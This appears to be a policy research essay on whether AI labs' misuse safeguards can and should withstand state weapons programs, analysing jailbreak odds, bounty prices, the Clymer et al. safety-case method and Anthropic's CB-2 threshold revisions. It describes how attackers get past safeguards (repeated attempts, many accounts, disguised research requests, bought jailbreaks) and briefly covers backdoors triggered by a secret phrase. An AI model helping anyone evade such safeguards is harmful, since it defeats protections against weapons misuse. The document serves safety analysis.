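Rescorla argued in July 2026 that developers cannot practically prevent sophisticated misuse. If that is right, no developer could meet a requirement to stop states while offering a capable model to the public. Attackers can keep trying until something works and need to succeed only occasionally, so the developer has to block every harmful request, including those that look exactly like legitimate ones, while still answering millions of legitimate requests.

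A patient attacker can get past safeguards that block most attempts. Meta's example pass mark is 40% safe responses under attack. If each attempt independently had a 60% chance of producing a harmful answer, an attacker who made five would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers blocked 99.7% of test prompts that used known jailbreaks, but an attacker with a 0.3% chance per attempt would still have about a 95% chance of at least one success in a thousand independent attempts.

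Real attempts aren't independent, since a method that fails once may fail every time. More importantly, the calculation assumes that an attacker can keep trying without losing anything. If a developer banned an account after ten blocked requests, a thousand attempts would use up about a hundred accounts. Each would need a plausible identity, and the pattern might lead investigators to the other accounts. OpenAI proposes testing how many accounts a red team can open before anyone notices. A state could probably set up a hundred accounts, but it would risk exposing the people and front companies behind them.

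A safeguard can therefore be useful without being impassable. OpenAI's own framework allows for this. A developer may show that its model resists jailbreaks, that its monitoring catches users "before they have achieved an unacceptable scale of harm", or that only trustworthy people have access. A standard for state-backed attackers could take the same form. For example, it could require safeguards strong enough that a skilled team would need at least a month, and would lose most of its accounts, before it obtained useful help.

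Of the six arguments, this is the only one about what engineers can achieve. It does not depend on how much experts gain from a model, but its implications do. If a model gave state programs little help, being unable to keep them out would hardly matter, but if it helped them a great deal, that would be a reason to withhold the most dangerous functions from the general public. OpenAI moved in this direction when it limited access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools.

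### Stricter blocking costs scientists and defenders

Security teams and vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge as attackers. A state's experts can phrase a request so that it looks like ordinary research, so a filter strict enough to stop them would have to block more legitimate questions too.

OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Meta recognises that offensive and defensive uses are hard to separate cleanly and wants to reduce "over-blocking". Google says more generally that safeguards should be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "balancing safety with innovation".

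Safeguards also use the developer's computing power. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Part of that goes to watching models that might act against their instructions, so not all of it should be attributed to preventing misuse, let alone misuse by states.

The obvious reply is trusted access, which Meta plans to offer to "qualified and trusted customers" where appropriate. This preserves much of the benefit, but a state could pass the vetting by applying through a real institute. Stricter vetting would again burden honest people, particularly independent researchers and those at small institutions who have trouble proving who they are.

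Some measures against states burden ordinary users much less than a stricter filter does. A developer can look for groups of accounts that split a suspicious project among them, fix jailbreaks faster, or hire investigators who know how intelligence services operate. It can do all of this without refusing more questions from honest biologists. The objection that safeguards burden ordinary users is therefore much stronger against banning more subjects than against improving detection.

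Whether stopping states is worth the burden on defenders depends partly on what models can do, so the answer can change as they improve. If models gave experts large uplift, the burden would remain, but a developer would have more reason to accept it. OpenAI imposed limits on Astra knowing that they would obstruct useful work. We can't tell from that decision how strict the limits would have to be to stop a state, or whether OpenAI would accept the additional obstruction.

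### States can use their own models or open-weight ones

A government that cannot get an answer from a commercial model may be able to get it elsewhere. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can run without safeguards. A few governments can also turn to AI companies in their own countries. If these alternatives are nearly as good, a commercial model's safeguards do little more than inconvenience the state.

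Google comes close to this argument when it lists what it considers before a release. It reasons that its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. OpenAI would consider relaxing its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model with weaker ones. But it would first have to confirm this rigorously, conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It would still have to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google lists the factor without these conditions. Neither company restricts the reasoning to states, so the reasoning could also lead to weaker protection against novices.

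The quality of the alternatives depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If the lag is only a few months, a safeguard on a closed model cannot keep a capability from states for long. Even that delay has some value, though how much depends on what the attacker wants to do.

Suppose an open-weight model matched Astra's cyber abilities in early March 2027, six months after OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Defenders with access to Astra could use those six months to find and repair flaws before states had an equally good tool for exploiting them. OpenAI wants its cyber-capable models to help defenders in this way. The extra time would do little to protect software that nobody updates.

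A biological weapons program might last for years, so waiting six months for a better open model would be a minor setback. Health authorities also can't fix human vulnerability to a new pathogen the way a software company fixes a flaw. The open-weight argument is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, as long as the gap in biological knowledge is similar.

The argument also assumes that every state has equally good alternatives. China has leading AI companies of its own, and some of them may have stronger models than they have released. North Korea is more likely to depend on whatever it can download or reach through a disguised account. State-linked groups have used commercial models despite the risk that the developer would see what they were doing, which suggests that they found the models worth that risk, if only for convenience.

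Developers who use this argument to exclude states also have to explain why it doesn't apply to everyone else. A novice can also download an open-weight model or pay someone to run it. Novices may have more trouble setting it up and removing its refusals, so the safeguard on the closed model still protects against some people. But this is a difference of degree, and if a short lag makes it pointless to block a government, it also removes much of the reason to block a moderately skilled terrorist group.

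If AI gave experts a large uplift, each month of delay would be more useful, particularly to defenders, but states would still get that uplift once open-weight models caught up. A developer could reasonably treat its safeguards as a way to delay state-backed attackers and tell governments how long it expected the delay to last.

### Governments have the intelligence and the authority

A developer may not be able to tell that a user works for a foreign weapons program, but a government may know from intercepted messages, informants or equipment purchases. Governments can also impose sanctions, expel diplomats, arrest agents and threaten retaliation, none of which a company can do. It therefore makes some sense for governments to be responsible for state attackers and for developers to concentrate on everyone else.

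The companies defer to governments most clearly where secrecy limits their own knowledge. OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development "outside a classified context" and plans to consult the US government about that risk. Meta says officials have knowledge it needs to assess some catastrophic risks. Neither company concludes that it may therefore ignore state attackers when it designs safeguards against biological or cyber misuse, though others could.

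The reply is that a government needs information only the developer has. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign institute is working on a pathogen without knowing that its staff are asking an American chatbot for help. The developer holds those conversations, can compare accounts and can cut them off within minutes. OpenAI lists closer contact with law enforcement as a possible safeguard. Google aims to inform the authorities if a model reaches one of its critical levels and poses an unmitigated risk to the public, but this commitment does not mention suspicious users.

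This division of work does not depend on how much experts gain from a model, but it requires the developer to look for state users and report them, even if its safeguards do not have to stop them. If a company also left states out of its monitoring, governments would have to discover the misuse without the conversations that could reveal it.

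## A safety case built on a novice attacker

Anthropic concluded in May 2025 that nobody could confidently quantify the risk that remained after its safeguards. In the same month, Clymer and colleagues published a worked example of how a developer might quantify such risk. Their imaginary developer estimates how much harm a guarded AI assistant would add each year, and releases the assistant only if the estimate stays below a threshold. The attacker in the example is a lone novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on a weapon, and nearly every step of the estimate relies on that description.

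The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped write the example. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one option among several, and AISI expected some developers to need different threat models or stricter thresholds. It is therefore fair to ask how well the method works when the attacker is a state program instead of a novice.

### From test questions to a risk estimate

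The imaginary developer knows that its model could help someone build a weapon if it had no safeguards, so it has to show that the safeguards bring the risk down to roughly that of a weaker model. It starts by expressing the acceptable risk as a number, such as expected deaths or financial damage per year.

Specialists then write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of building the weapon, in about the proportions a real attacker would need. Red-teamers try to get the answers out of the guarded model, in any order they like. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). Each red-teamer's evasion-cost curve plots the requests fulfilled against the time spent on evasion.

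The set of requests has to represent what a novice would ask, so it would include many questions a trained virologist could already answer. A state program might want only three difficult answers. If the red team got those three and failed on 97 others, the safeguards would look strong on the curve, even though the state would have everything it wanted.

Clymer and colleagues require red-teamers who are more skilled on average than a novice, have at least as much money, and know at least as much about the safeguards. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for success and drops the weakest performers. The contractors may not own shares in the company, since a shareholder might want the model to pass. These precautions should produce a team that outperforms most novices, which makes the test cautious for novice attackers. They can't ensure that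 the contractors are better than the people an intelligence service would use, so the test may be too lenient when the attacker is a state.

The developer tests bans separately. Constantly losing accounts would slow the red team and make its results erratic, so the developer leaves the accounts open, tells red-teamers when they would have lost one, and adds the time needed to replace it to their total. A second team estimates this time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods the team can't try. If a novice needs a week to replace an account, ten bans add ten weeks to the project, whereas a government that issues its own identity documents might need only an afternoon per account.

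In the test, the developer retrains on new jailbreaks every day, or after every three fulfilled requests if that comes sooner. The threshold is three because experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. But twenty government scientists could use three each, so a state might collect sixty answers before the next retraining.

### How delay becomes risk

Time spent on evasion reduces risk only if it makes attackers give up or fail. To estimate how often that happens, the developer asks experts for two further inputs. The first, the time-cost curve, gives an attacker's chance of success after a given amount of time on the project. The experts draw one curve for attackers with no AI and another for attackers with the unguarded model. The second is a distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep going.

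Safeguards shift the unguarded model's curve to the right, because the attacker reaches each stage later by however long the evasion took. The uplift model then combines everything into one estimate:

added risk per year = attempts per year × damage per success × (average chance of success with the guarded model − average chance with no model)

The averages account for how long different attackers persist. Clymer and colleagues' equation for the no-AI case uses the unguarded model's curve, apparently by mistake. Taken literally, it would make the added risk zero or negative for any safeguard.

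How much the safeguards reduce risk depends heavily on how long the attacker persists. Suppose a project requires 90 answers from the model, and the attacker can use three a day. Anyone who gets all 90 has a 10% chance of success, and nobody succeeds without them. Getting them takes 30 days with the unguarded model and 90 with the guarded one, because evading the safeguards adds 60 days.

- novices: 40% last for 30 days but only 2% last for 90, so the average chance of success falls from 4% to 0.2%, a cut of 95%
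- state programs: all of them last for 30 days and 80% last for 90, so the average chance falls from 10% to 8%, a cut of 20%

The safeguard and the delay are the same in both cases. The second figure probably makes the safeguard look more effective than it is, because a state could have ten people looking for jailbreaks at once and finish the 60 days of evasion much sooner.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. This simplification is reasonable for someone trying to reproduce a known weapon. But a state's scientists might use the model to make their weapon deadlier, which would raise the damage per success, and the formula treats that damage as fixed.

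The developer allows itself a month to respond if the estimated risk starts to climb towards the threshold. Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month was enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need a long time to turn answers into a weapon. A state program might be nearly finished and need only the last few answers. It would also keep its jailbreak secret, and the month begins only when the developer notices a problem. The red team keeps searching after release and might find the same method, but until it did, the developer's estimate wouldn't change.

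Clymer and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They write that their argument is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave threats that develop too quickly for repairs as an open question.

### How the argument leaves states out

The safety case consists of numbered claims. C0 is the conclusion, that the assistant does not raise a class of risk above the threshold. It rests on three others:

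- C1: the assistant could raise that risk only by helping novices along the pathway that the developer studied
- C2: the safeguards and the developer's responses keep the risk from that pathway below the threshold
- C3: the safeguards stay in place and keep working

All the testing described so far supports C2. C1 excludes states from the safety case. It is a factual claim, and the evidence for it is the judgement of experts who have seen the results of capability tests. If the model would also help a state program a great deal, C1 is false and C0 no longer follows, however well the safeguards perform against novices. The outline at the start of the paper mentions novices in C1, but the full version refers only to "pathway Y", so someone who read only the full version could easily miss that states are excluded.

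A developer in this position has two honest options. It can produce evidence that the model adds little to what states can already do, which is how Anthropic justified excluding them in 2025. Or it can narrow C0 to cover only harm by novices. The narrower argument might be sound, but it would show only that novices can't do much harm with the model, not that the model is safe to release.

Some of the smaller pieces of evidence also depend on the attacker being a novice. An attacker could plant material in a model's training data so that the model behaves normally in tests and complies when it sees a secret phrase. Clymer and colleagues dismiss this possibility, arguing that nobody capable of it would plausibly want to help novices make pathogens, but a government could do it to help its own scientists.

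The evidence for C3 includes the judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards, but an intelligence service might be both. Safeguards can also lapse without an attacker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate a model's answers, from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them.

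According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found 62 suspicious ones that did not come from red-teamers, but no evidence of concerning misuse in them. It also relied on its usual assumption that serious help takes weeks of questions. This reasoning is reassuring about a novice, but much less so about a government biologist who had taken a job with one of the vendors and wanted only a few answers.

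### What $30,000 and $10 million buy

Red-teamers may spend only as much on jailbreaks, for example on the dark web, as the novice could, and the developer buys only jailbreaks within that same budget. If a jailbreak costs $45,000, the red team can't afford it and the developer leaves it on the market, where a state program can buy it.

Bounties give a rough idea of what a jailbreak might cost. Anthropic's top reward in May 2025 implied a rate of $520 an hour, at which a novice with $30,000 could buy about 58 hours of work. A universal jailbreak took 50 hours on average, so the novice could just about afford one. By February 2026, Anthropic was offering up to $45,000, more than the novice's whole budget. At that price, the $10 million that RAND assumes for a leading state-sponsored group would pay for about 222 jailbreaks.

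Other bounties would give different estimates. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an earlier program, and OpenAI (2026) raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July.

| Top reward for one universal jailbreak | Jailbreaks for $30,000 | Jailbreaks for $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 (Anthropic, earlier program) | 2 | 666 |
| $26,000 (Anthropic, May 2025) | 1 | 384 |
| $45,000 (Anthropic, February 2026) | 0 | 222 |
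| $50,000 (OpenAI, July 2026) | 0 | 200 |

Companies set these rewards themselves, so they aren't market prices. A company may raise its reward because jailbreaks have become harder to find, or because it wants more people to look. The novice in the table goes from affording two jailbreaks to affording none, but we can't tell from the rewards alone whether any safeguard improved.

The 50-hour average is also shaky, because it comes from only four successes. HackerOne, which hosted the challenge, reported in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that only one of the four winning teams used a universal jailbreak. Another team's method was borderline, and the other two combined several narrower jailbreaks. The teams shared $55,000. If each spent 50 hours, they earned $275 an hour, and at that rate $30,000 would buy 109 hours instead of 58.

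Criminals could charge more or less for a jailbreak than a bounty pays. They may want extra money because helping a weapons project risks prison, but they can also charge each buyer less because they can sell the same jailbreak to several.

A state may not need to buy jailbreaks from anyone. At $520 an hour, $10 million pays for about 19,200 hours of work, or nearly ten people full time for a year. That is a more realistic use of the money than buying 222 different jailbreaks, since Anthropic's bounty hunters have found only a limited number. But the two budgets are so far apart that errors in the price of a jailbreak hardly matter. Even at $900,000 each, twenty times Anthropic's 2026 reward, the state-sponsored group could afford eleven.

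### One safeguard, two verdicts

A second invented example shows how ignoring state attackers can change the decision to release a model. Suppose a model without safeguards would add 100 units of expected harm a year, and the developer will tolerate 20. As in the 90-day example, the safeguards remove 95% of the expected harm from novices and 20% of the expected harm from states. Whether the model stays within that limit depends on how much of the 100 units comes from each group.

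| Risk before safeguards | Novice risk left | State risk left | Total left | Verdict | Verdict without states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 from novices, 10 from states | 4.5 | 8 | 12.5 | Pass | Pass, with 4.5 |
| 50 from novices, 50 from states | 2.5 | 40 | 42.5 | Fail | Pass, with 2.5 |

If the developer leaves states out of the sum, the model passes both times. It even appears safer the second time, because the novice risk falls from 4.5 units to 2.5, although the true total more than triples.

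With these safeguards, the model passes only if novices account for at least 80 of the 100 units of risk. In the second case, it would fail even if the safeguards removed all of the novice risk, because 40 units from states would remain. The developer would have to remove 65% of the state risk instead of 20%, or limit who can use the model.

These percentages refer to expected harm, which is much harder to measure than the share of attacks that a classifier blocks. Anthropic reported that its first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, blocking about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. That 95% should not go in the table, because a patient attacker can try again after a failure.

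The split of risk between novices and states is even harder to estimate. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it was unsure about the characteristics and skill of the people who might misuse its models. Experts could have good reasons to put the state share at 10 units or at 50, and the verdict would depend on which experts the developer asked. This uncertainty is a reason to report the estimate separately from the total, but not to set the state share at zero, which is also an estimate and probably a worse one.

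### A result for each class of attacker

A developer could publish a separate result for each class of attacker, so readers can see where the safeguards are weak. Clymer and colleagues' formula allows this, since a developer can rerun it with different assumptions about the number of attempts, the effort needed to evade the safeguards and the attacker's willingness to persist. Separate results would also keep a well-tested figure for novices apart from a rough guess about states.

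Anthropic already does something similar when it rates CB-1 (known weapons) and CB-2 (novel ones) separately. But the two threat models differ in weapon as well as attacker, so a state program that wants help with a known weapon fits neither.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic has drafted a scale that grades jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that greatly speeds up experts' work can get the top score for added capability, but it gets zero for ease of access if finding it takes months of specialist work.

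That zero makes sense if the main worry is that a jailbreak will spread among amateurs. A state can have specialists work for months, so the same jailbreak deserves a higher score when the attacker is a state. Anthropic may raise a grade when the formula understates the danger, but a single grade would still cover both attackers, while separate grades for amateurs and states would show the difference.

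The main objection to reporting a result for states is that no red team can credibly imitate one. NIST's doubts about whether companies can imitate a serious attacker apply most strongly when the attacker is a government. Contractors can't forge passports or blackmail an employee, and a developer is unlikely to pay a hundred people to attack its model for a year. A reassuring result labeled "state" could mislead everyone who relied on it.

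This objection is strong only when the safeguards hold. If six contractors fail to get past them, the developer has learned little about what a state could do. But if the contractors get through in nine days, a state probably could too, since it could hire six people like them. The test can therefore show that safeguards are too weak to stop a state, but not that they are strong enough. That is still useful to a government deciding how much to rely on the safeguards.

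A developer can also offset some of its red team's disadvantages. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind gives its red team extra advantages because a real attacker might put in much more effort. A developer could suspend bans, explain how its classifiers work, or tell red-teamers the correct answers in advance so they know where the model's replies are wrong. Clymer and colleagues consider that last option the most cautious but least realistic way to run the test.

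Nobody knows how many months of a state's work such advantages are worth. Google DeepMind similarly acknowledges that red-teaming measures how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, and that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk. A developer can avoid some of the guesswork by labelling each result with the resources used in the test, such as "six experts, fifty accounts, nine days". A government can then use its own intelligence to judge who could match those resources.

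Separate results also have drawbacks. Attackers could use detailed ones to work out how much effort they would need, so a developer might give the full figures to governments and publish only a summary. The decision to release a model is also less automatic with a list of results than with a single threshold. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious tests can amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no good reason. A result for state attackers would have that effect if regulators treated every failure as grounds for a ban, but it need not if they treated it as information about a risk that somebody else has to manage.

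To report its verdict honestly, a developer has to state at least the attacker it considered, the budget it tested and the risk it left uncounted. In the second case in the table, the developer could report that its safeguards reduced the risk from lone novices to 2.5 units, and that its red-teamers had three months and $30,000 each. It would also say that it hadn't tested the safeguards against anyone with more time or money, and that its experts expected about 40 units of risk to remain from state programs, with a wide margin of error. It might still release the model, but it couldn't claim that the total risk was below 20 units.

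## Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons and its 2026 revision

Anthropic assesses better-resourced attackers separately, under a threat model it calls CB-2. Its February 2026 Risk Report excluded targeted state programs from the attackers the company's safeguards were meant to withstand, but treated secret weapons programs as a priority threat. These positions were consistent only while Anthropic's models were of little use to such programs.

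In February, Anthropic described CB-2 as covering moderately resourced attackers, such as teams with expert backing, who develop and use a new chemical or biological weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. The company was mainly concerned about "moderately well-resourced programs". Treaties prohibit such programs, but Anthropic pointed to "credible evidence" that some operate in secret. Its source was a US State Department report on compliance with arms control treaties, so the company evidently had governments in mind, although the definition does not use the word "state". Anthropic planned to consider smaller groups and individuals once AI could help them build such weapons too.

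In this scenario, AI does the work of a team of world-class experts, suggesting ideas and helping design and improve the weapon. Anthropic thought a catastrophe highly unlikely, because a program would have to attempt such a weapon, succeed, and then release it on purpose or by accident. It still prioritized the threat because of the possible damage, and because it doubted that AI could help defenders against such weapons as much as it helped attackers.

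### A low rating based on limited capability

Anthropic relied on classifiers, vetting and bounties for known weapons, but the only measure it listed for novel weapons in February was continued monitoring of what its models could do. It had not extended its classifiers to cover all the questions a novel weapons program might ask, because blocking them could hold back useful research in the life sciences. The company wasn't sure it could get the risk very low by any means whose benefits would outweigh the harm to society.

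It therefore attributed the low risk to "our models' limited capabilities". Monitoring can show that a model has become dangerous, but doesn't stop anyone from using the model. Each improvement in the models would weaken the case for low risk unless Anthropic added safeguards.

The evidence on capability was already mixed. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, scored 0.603 on a test of creative biology, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. It also scored slightly higher than people on a set of hard problems in biological data analysis, 0.615 to 0.573.

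Trials with human experts were more reassuring. In one, PhD-level scientists tried to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their protocols averaged 5.6 critical errors, and Anthropic considered an average of 1.8 enough to rule out the level of danger it was testing for. Experts who spent two days on weapons design with the model found that it made research faster and broader but didn't consistently produce original ideas.

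An error count is less reassuring when the threat is a state program, because the program's own specialists could catch the errors. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not yet worked out which kinds of AI help would matter most to a novel weapons program.

### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

The Risk Report used the threshold from version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) repeated it word for word in April, and the changes listed for version 3.2 concern only oversight and external review. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in version 3.3, on 26 May. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains the new text and lists no further change to the threshold in its changelog.

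| | Versions 3.0 to 3.2 | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help threat actors" | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
| Who uses it | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "A well-resourced team" |
| For what task | To "create/obtain and deploy" weapons | To complete "end-to-end agent design and deployment" |
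| Possible damage | "Far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | "Catastrophic harm", which a footnote explains as comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with what | Silent | Having to recruit one of a small number of "world-leading specialists" |

Footnotes in version 3.4 make the new terms more concrete. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top universities. The "small number" of specialists could be in the hundreds. The baseline for comparison is a world where the team has only the best AI models of 2023.

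The change from helping to substituting matters most for state programs. If a program has money and good young biologists but cannot recruit a leading specialist, a model that lets it design and deploy a weapon anyway crosses the new threshold. If another program already employs such a specialist and the model halves the time the work takes, that significant help could count under the old wording, but the model hasn't replaced anyone. Large state programs are the most likely to have their own specialists, so the new wording is less suited to them than to middling programs that lack one.

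Other changes make the threshold easier to cross. A weapon now counts if it is as destructive as COVID-19, but previously it had to be far worse. The 2023 baseline also stops a developer from comparing each model only with the slightly weaker one before it and concluding each time that little has changed.

Anthropic (2026) said in its list of policy updates that it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". It did not explain in the list what was wrong with the old wording or how its models would have fared under either version.

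### The June verdict on Mythos 5

Fourteen days after the revision, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), anyone could use Fable 5, but its safeguards passed questions on some risky subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, available to a small group of approved partners, was the same model with safeguards lifted in some areas.

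Anthropic wrote in the system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic (2026) also expected the model to speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

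The strongest evidence for crossing the threshold came from an exercise in which six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist produced better and more feasible plans than all three teams with a specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

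This result is close to what the new threshold describes, since generalists with the model matched specialists. But only six teams took part, and all of them had the model, so the exercise did not directly measure how much the model helped. The figure for working days is the graders' estimate.

Anthropic also considered a test in which models predicted whether altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. Some earlier models did worse when given training data that was easy to use incorrectly. Mythos 5 did not, which suggested to Anthropic that the model's scientific judgment had improved. Outside experts called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

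However, the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and its strategic judgment was poor. It sometimes continued with a plan after noticing a flaw, and its timelines were too optimistic. In a trial of catastrophic biological scenarios, five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift, but all of their plans had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it did not know whether any would work.

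It gave two further reasons for caution about the high scores. AI often does worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and getting the best science out of a model takes expertise in both science and AI. Among the chemists who tested Mythos 5, those who already knew more got more from it.

These weaknesses are good evidence that Mythos 5 cannot replace a leading specialist. They are much weaker evidence that it would add little to a state program that already has one, because the program's scientists and laboratories could make up for many of the weaknesses.

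### The August ratings

Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August, covered its models up to 15 July. According to The Next Web, the company found that the models may significantly uplift the relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. The models might therefore have crossed the old threshold, but the uplift finding is not a formal verdict on that, because the old wording also required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

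Anthropic rated the risks from known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel weapons, according to a news story republished by the trading platform Webull. The rating for known weapons had risen from "very low but not negligible" in February. The rating for novel weapons was the same as in February, even though Anthropic had said in June that this risk was higher than for any previous model, so "low" evidently covers a fairly wide range.

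Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, gives the numbers behind the rating for novel weapons:

- chance that a given attacker tries to develop such a weapon: 1–10%
- chance that an attempt succeeds: 1–10%
- chance that somebody then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, within a decade: 5–20%

Multiplying the low figures gives a chance of 1 in 200,000 for each attacker, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is ten times higher at both ends and would fit an assumption of about ten attackers.

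The top of the range is about 0.2% a year. Anthropic expects the damage to be at least ten times that of COVID-19, so the average yearly harm would equal at least 2% of a COVID-19 pandemic. The company estimates that even a 1% yearly chance of an event on that scale could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. These figures are for the whole catastrophe, and AI would be responsible for only part of it, but they show how much harm a "low" rating can include.

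Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low. Anthropic believes secret programs exist, so a 1–10% chance of an attempt seems small, at least for large countries that think they could succeed. The chance of success also depends on how much AI helps. If a better model doubled every attacker's chance of success, the total risk would double too, even if the model did not replace any specialists.

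### Later models, up to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic judged in July that Claude Opus 5 did not have CB-2 capabilities. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and gave the model's public version, Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2. Its main criticism was that the verdict depended too heavily on a few people's subjective judgments. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human tests, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The review also found no sign that Anthropic had asked a third party to check its CB conclusions, although it had done so for other risks.

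The reviewers suspected that one automated test understated what the model could do. Human participants had two to three hours to analyse and design RNA sequences, and the reviewers estimated that participants had two to ten times the model's resources. A state program could pay for far more computing than the test allowed.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. If one came, Anthropic might not learn that its models could replace leading specialists until people were already using them.

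### A better test or a moved mark

The new wording arguably describes the danger more accurately. Nearly any capable research tool helps experts, and "significantly" leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it. In February, experts found that Opus 4.6 made their research faster and broader, but Anthropic still concluded that it could not significantly help attackers. Another developer could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. The new wording identifies a specific obstacle, the shortage of leading specialists. Researchers can test whether a model overcomes it by comparing generalists who have the model with specialists, much as the crop exercise did.

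The changes to the damage and the baseline also support this reading. A company that only wanted a threshold its models would not cross would have had no reason to include less destructive weapons or to fix the comparison at 2023.

One objection to the revision is its timing. Anthropic rewrote the threshold two weeks before it released a model that it said could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers. Under the old wording, it would have had to explain how significant uplift differed from significant help. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic "moved some goalposts", and argued that a company should need much stronger grounds for loosening a rule when a release is pending. He considers the shortage of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the wording to suit the model, since it may equally have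 noticed the problem with the old wording because a model was approaching the threshold.

The more important objection is that a model can be very dangerous without replacing anyone. The expert team in the earlier invented example might still need every specialist, even though its chance of success rises from 40% to 60%. Mowshowitz adds that a program held up by one or a few problems might need only one conversation with a model.

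The new threshold is therefore better for testing whether AI has removed the need for rare experts, but worse for deciding when to apply safeguards against state programs, which also benefit from faster work. Anthropic could have used both thresholds, keeping "significantly help" as the lower one with its own safeguards and adding "functionally substitute" above it.

### Safeguards below the threshold

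Crossing the threshold would have had limited consequences in any case. Under both the old and the new wording, Anthropic plans to respond by extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3, its 2025 safeguards, to more uses of the model. It would also identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise governments on how to detect them. Its separate recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. A developer should argue convincingly that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe, and even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak its models reliably. But Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally.

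Anthropic made the largest reduction in its commitments in February 2026, three months before the new wording. When it rewrote the whole policy that month, it dropped the 2025 requirement of ASL-4 protections for models that substantially helped moderately resourced state programs.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, so it did not have to take even the planned steps, but it took some of them anyway. Fable 5 had new classifiers that covered biology much more broadly than the earlier ones. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of questions they caught "sometimes comically" broad. Users who triggered the classifiers in Anthropic's own apps got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

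The company had sophisticated attackers in mind when it did this. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that such attackers can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. A government scientist can easily fool a classifier that looks for signs of bad intent, but a classifier that blocks a whole subject works on anyone who uses the public model, whatever they say about themselves, unless they find a jailbreak or can disguise the subject too.

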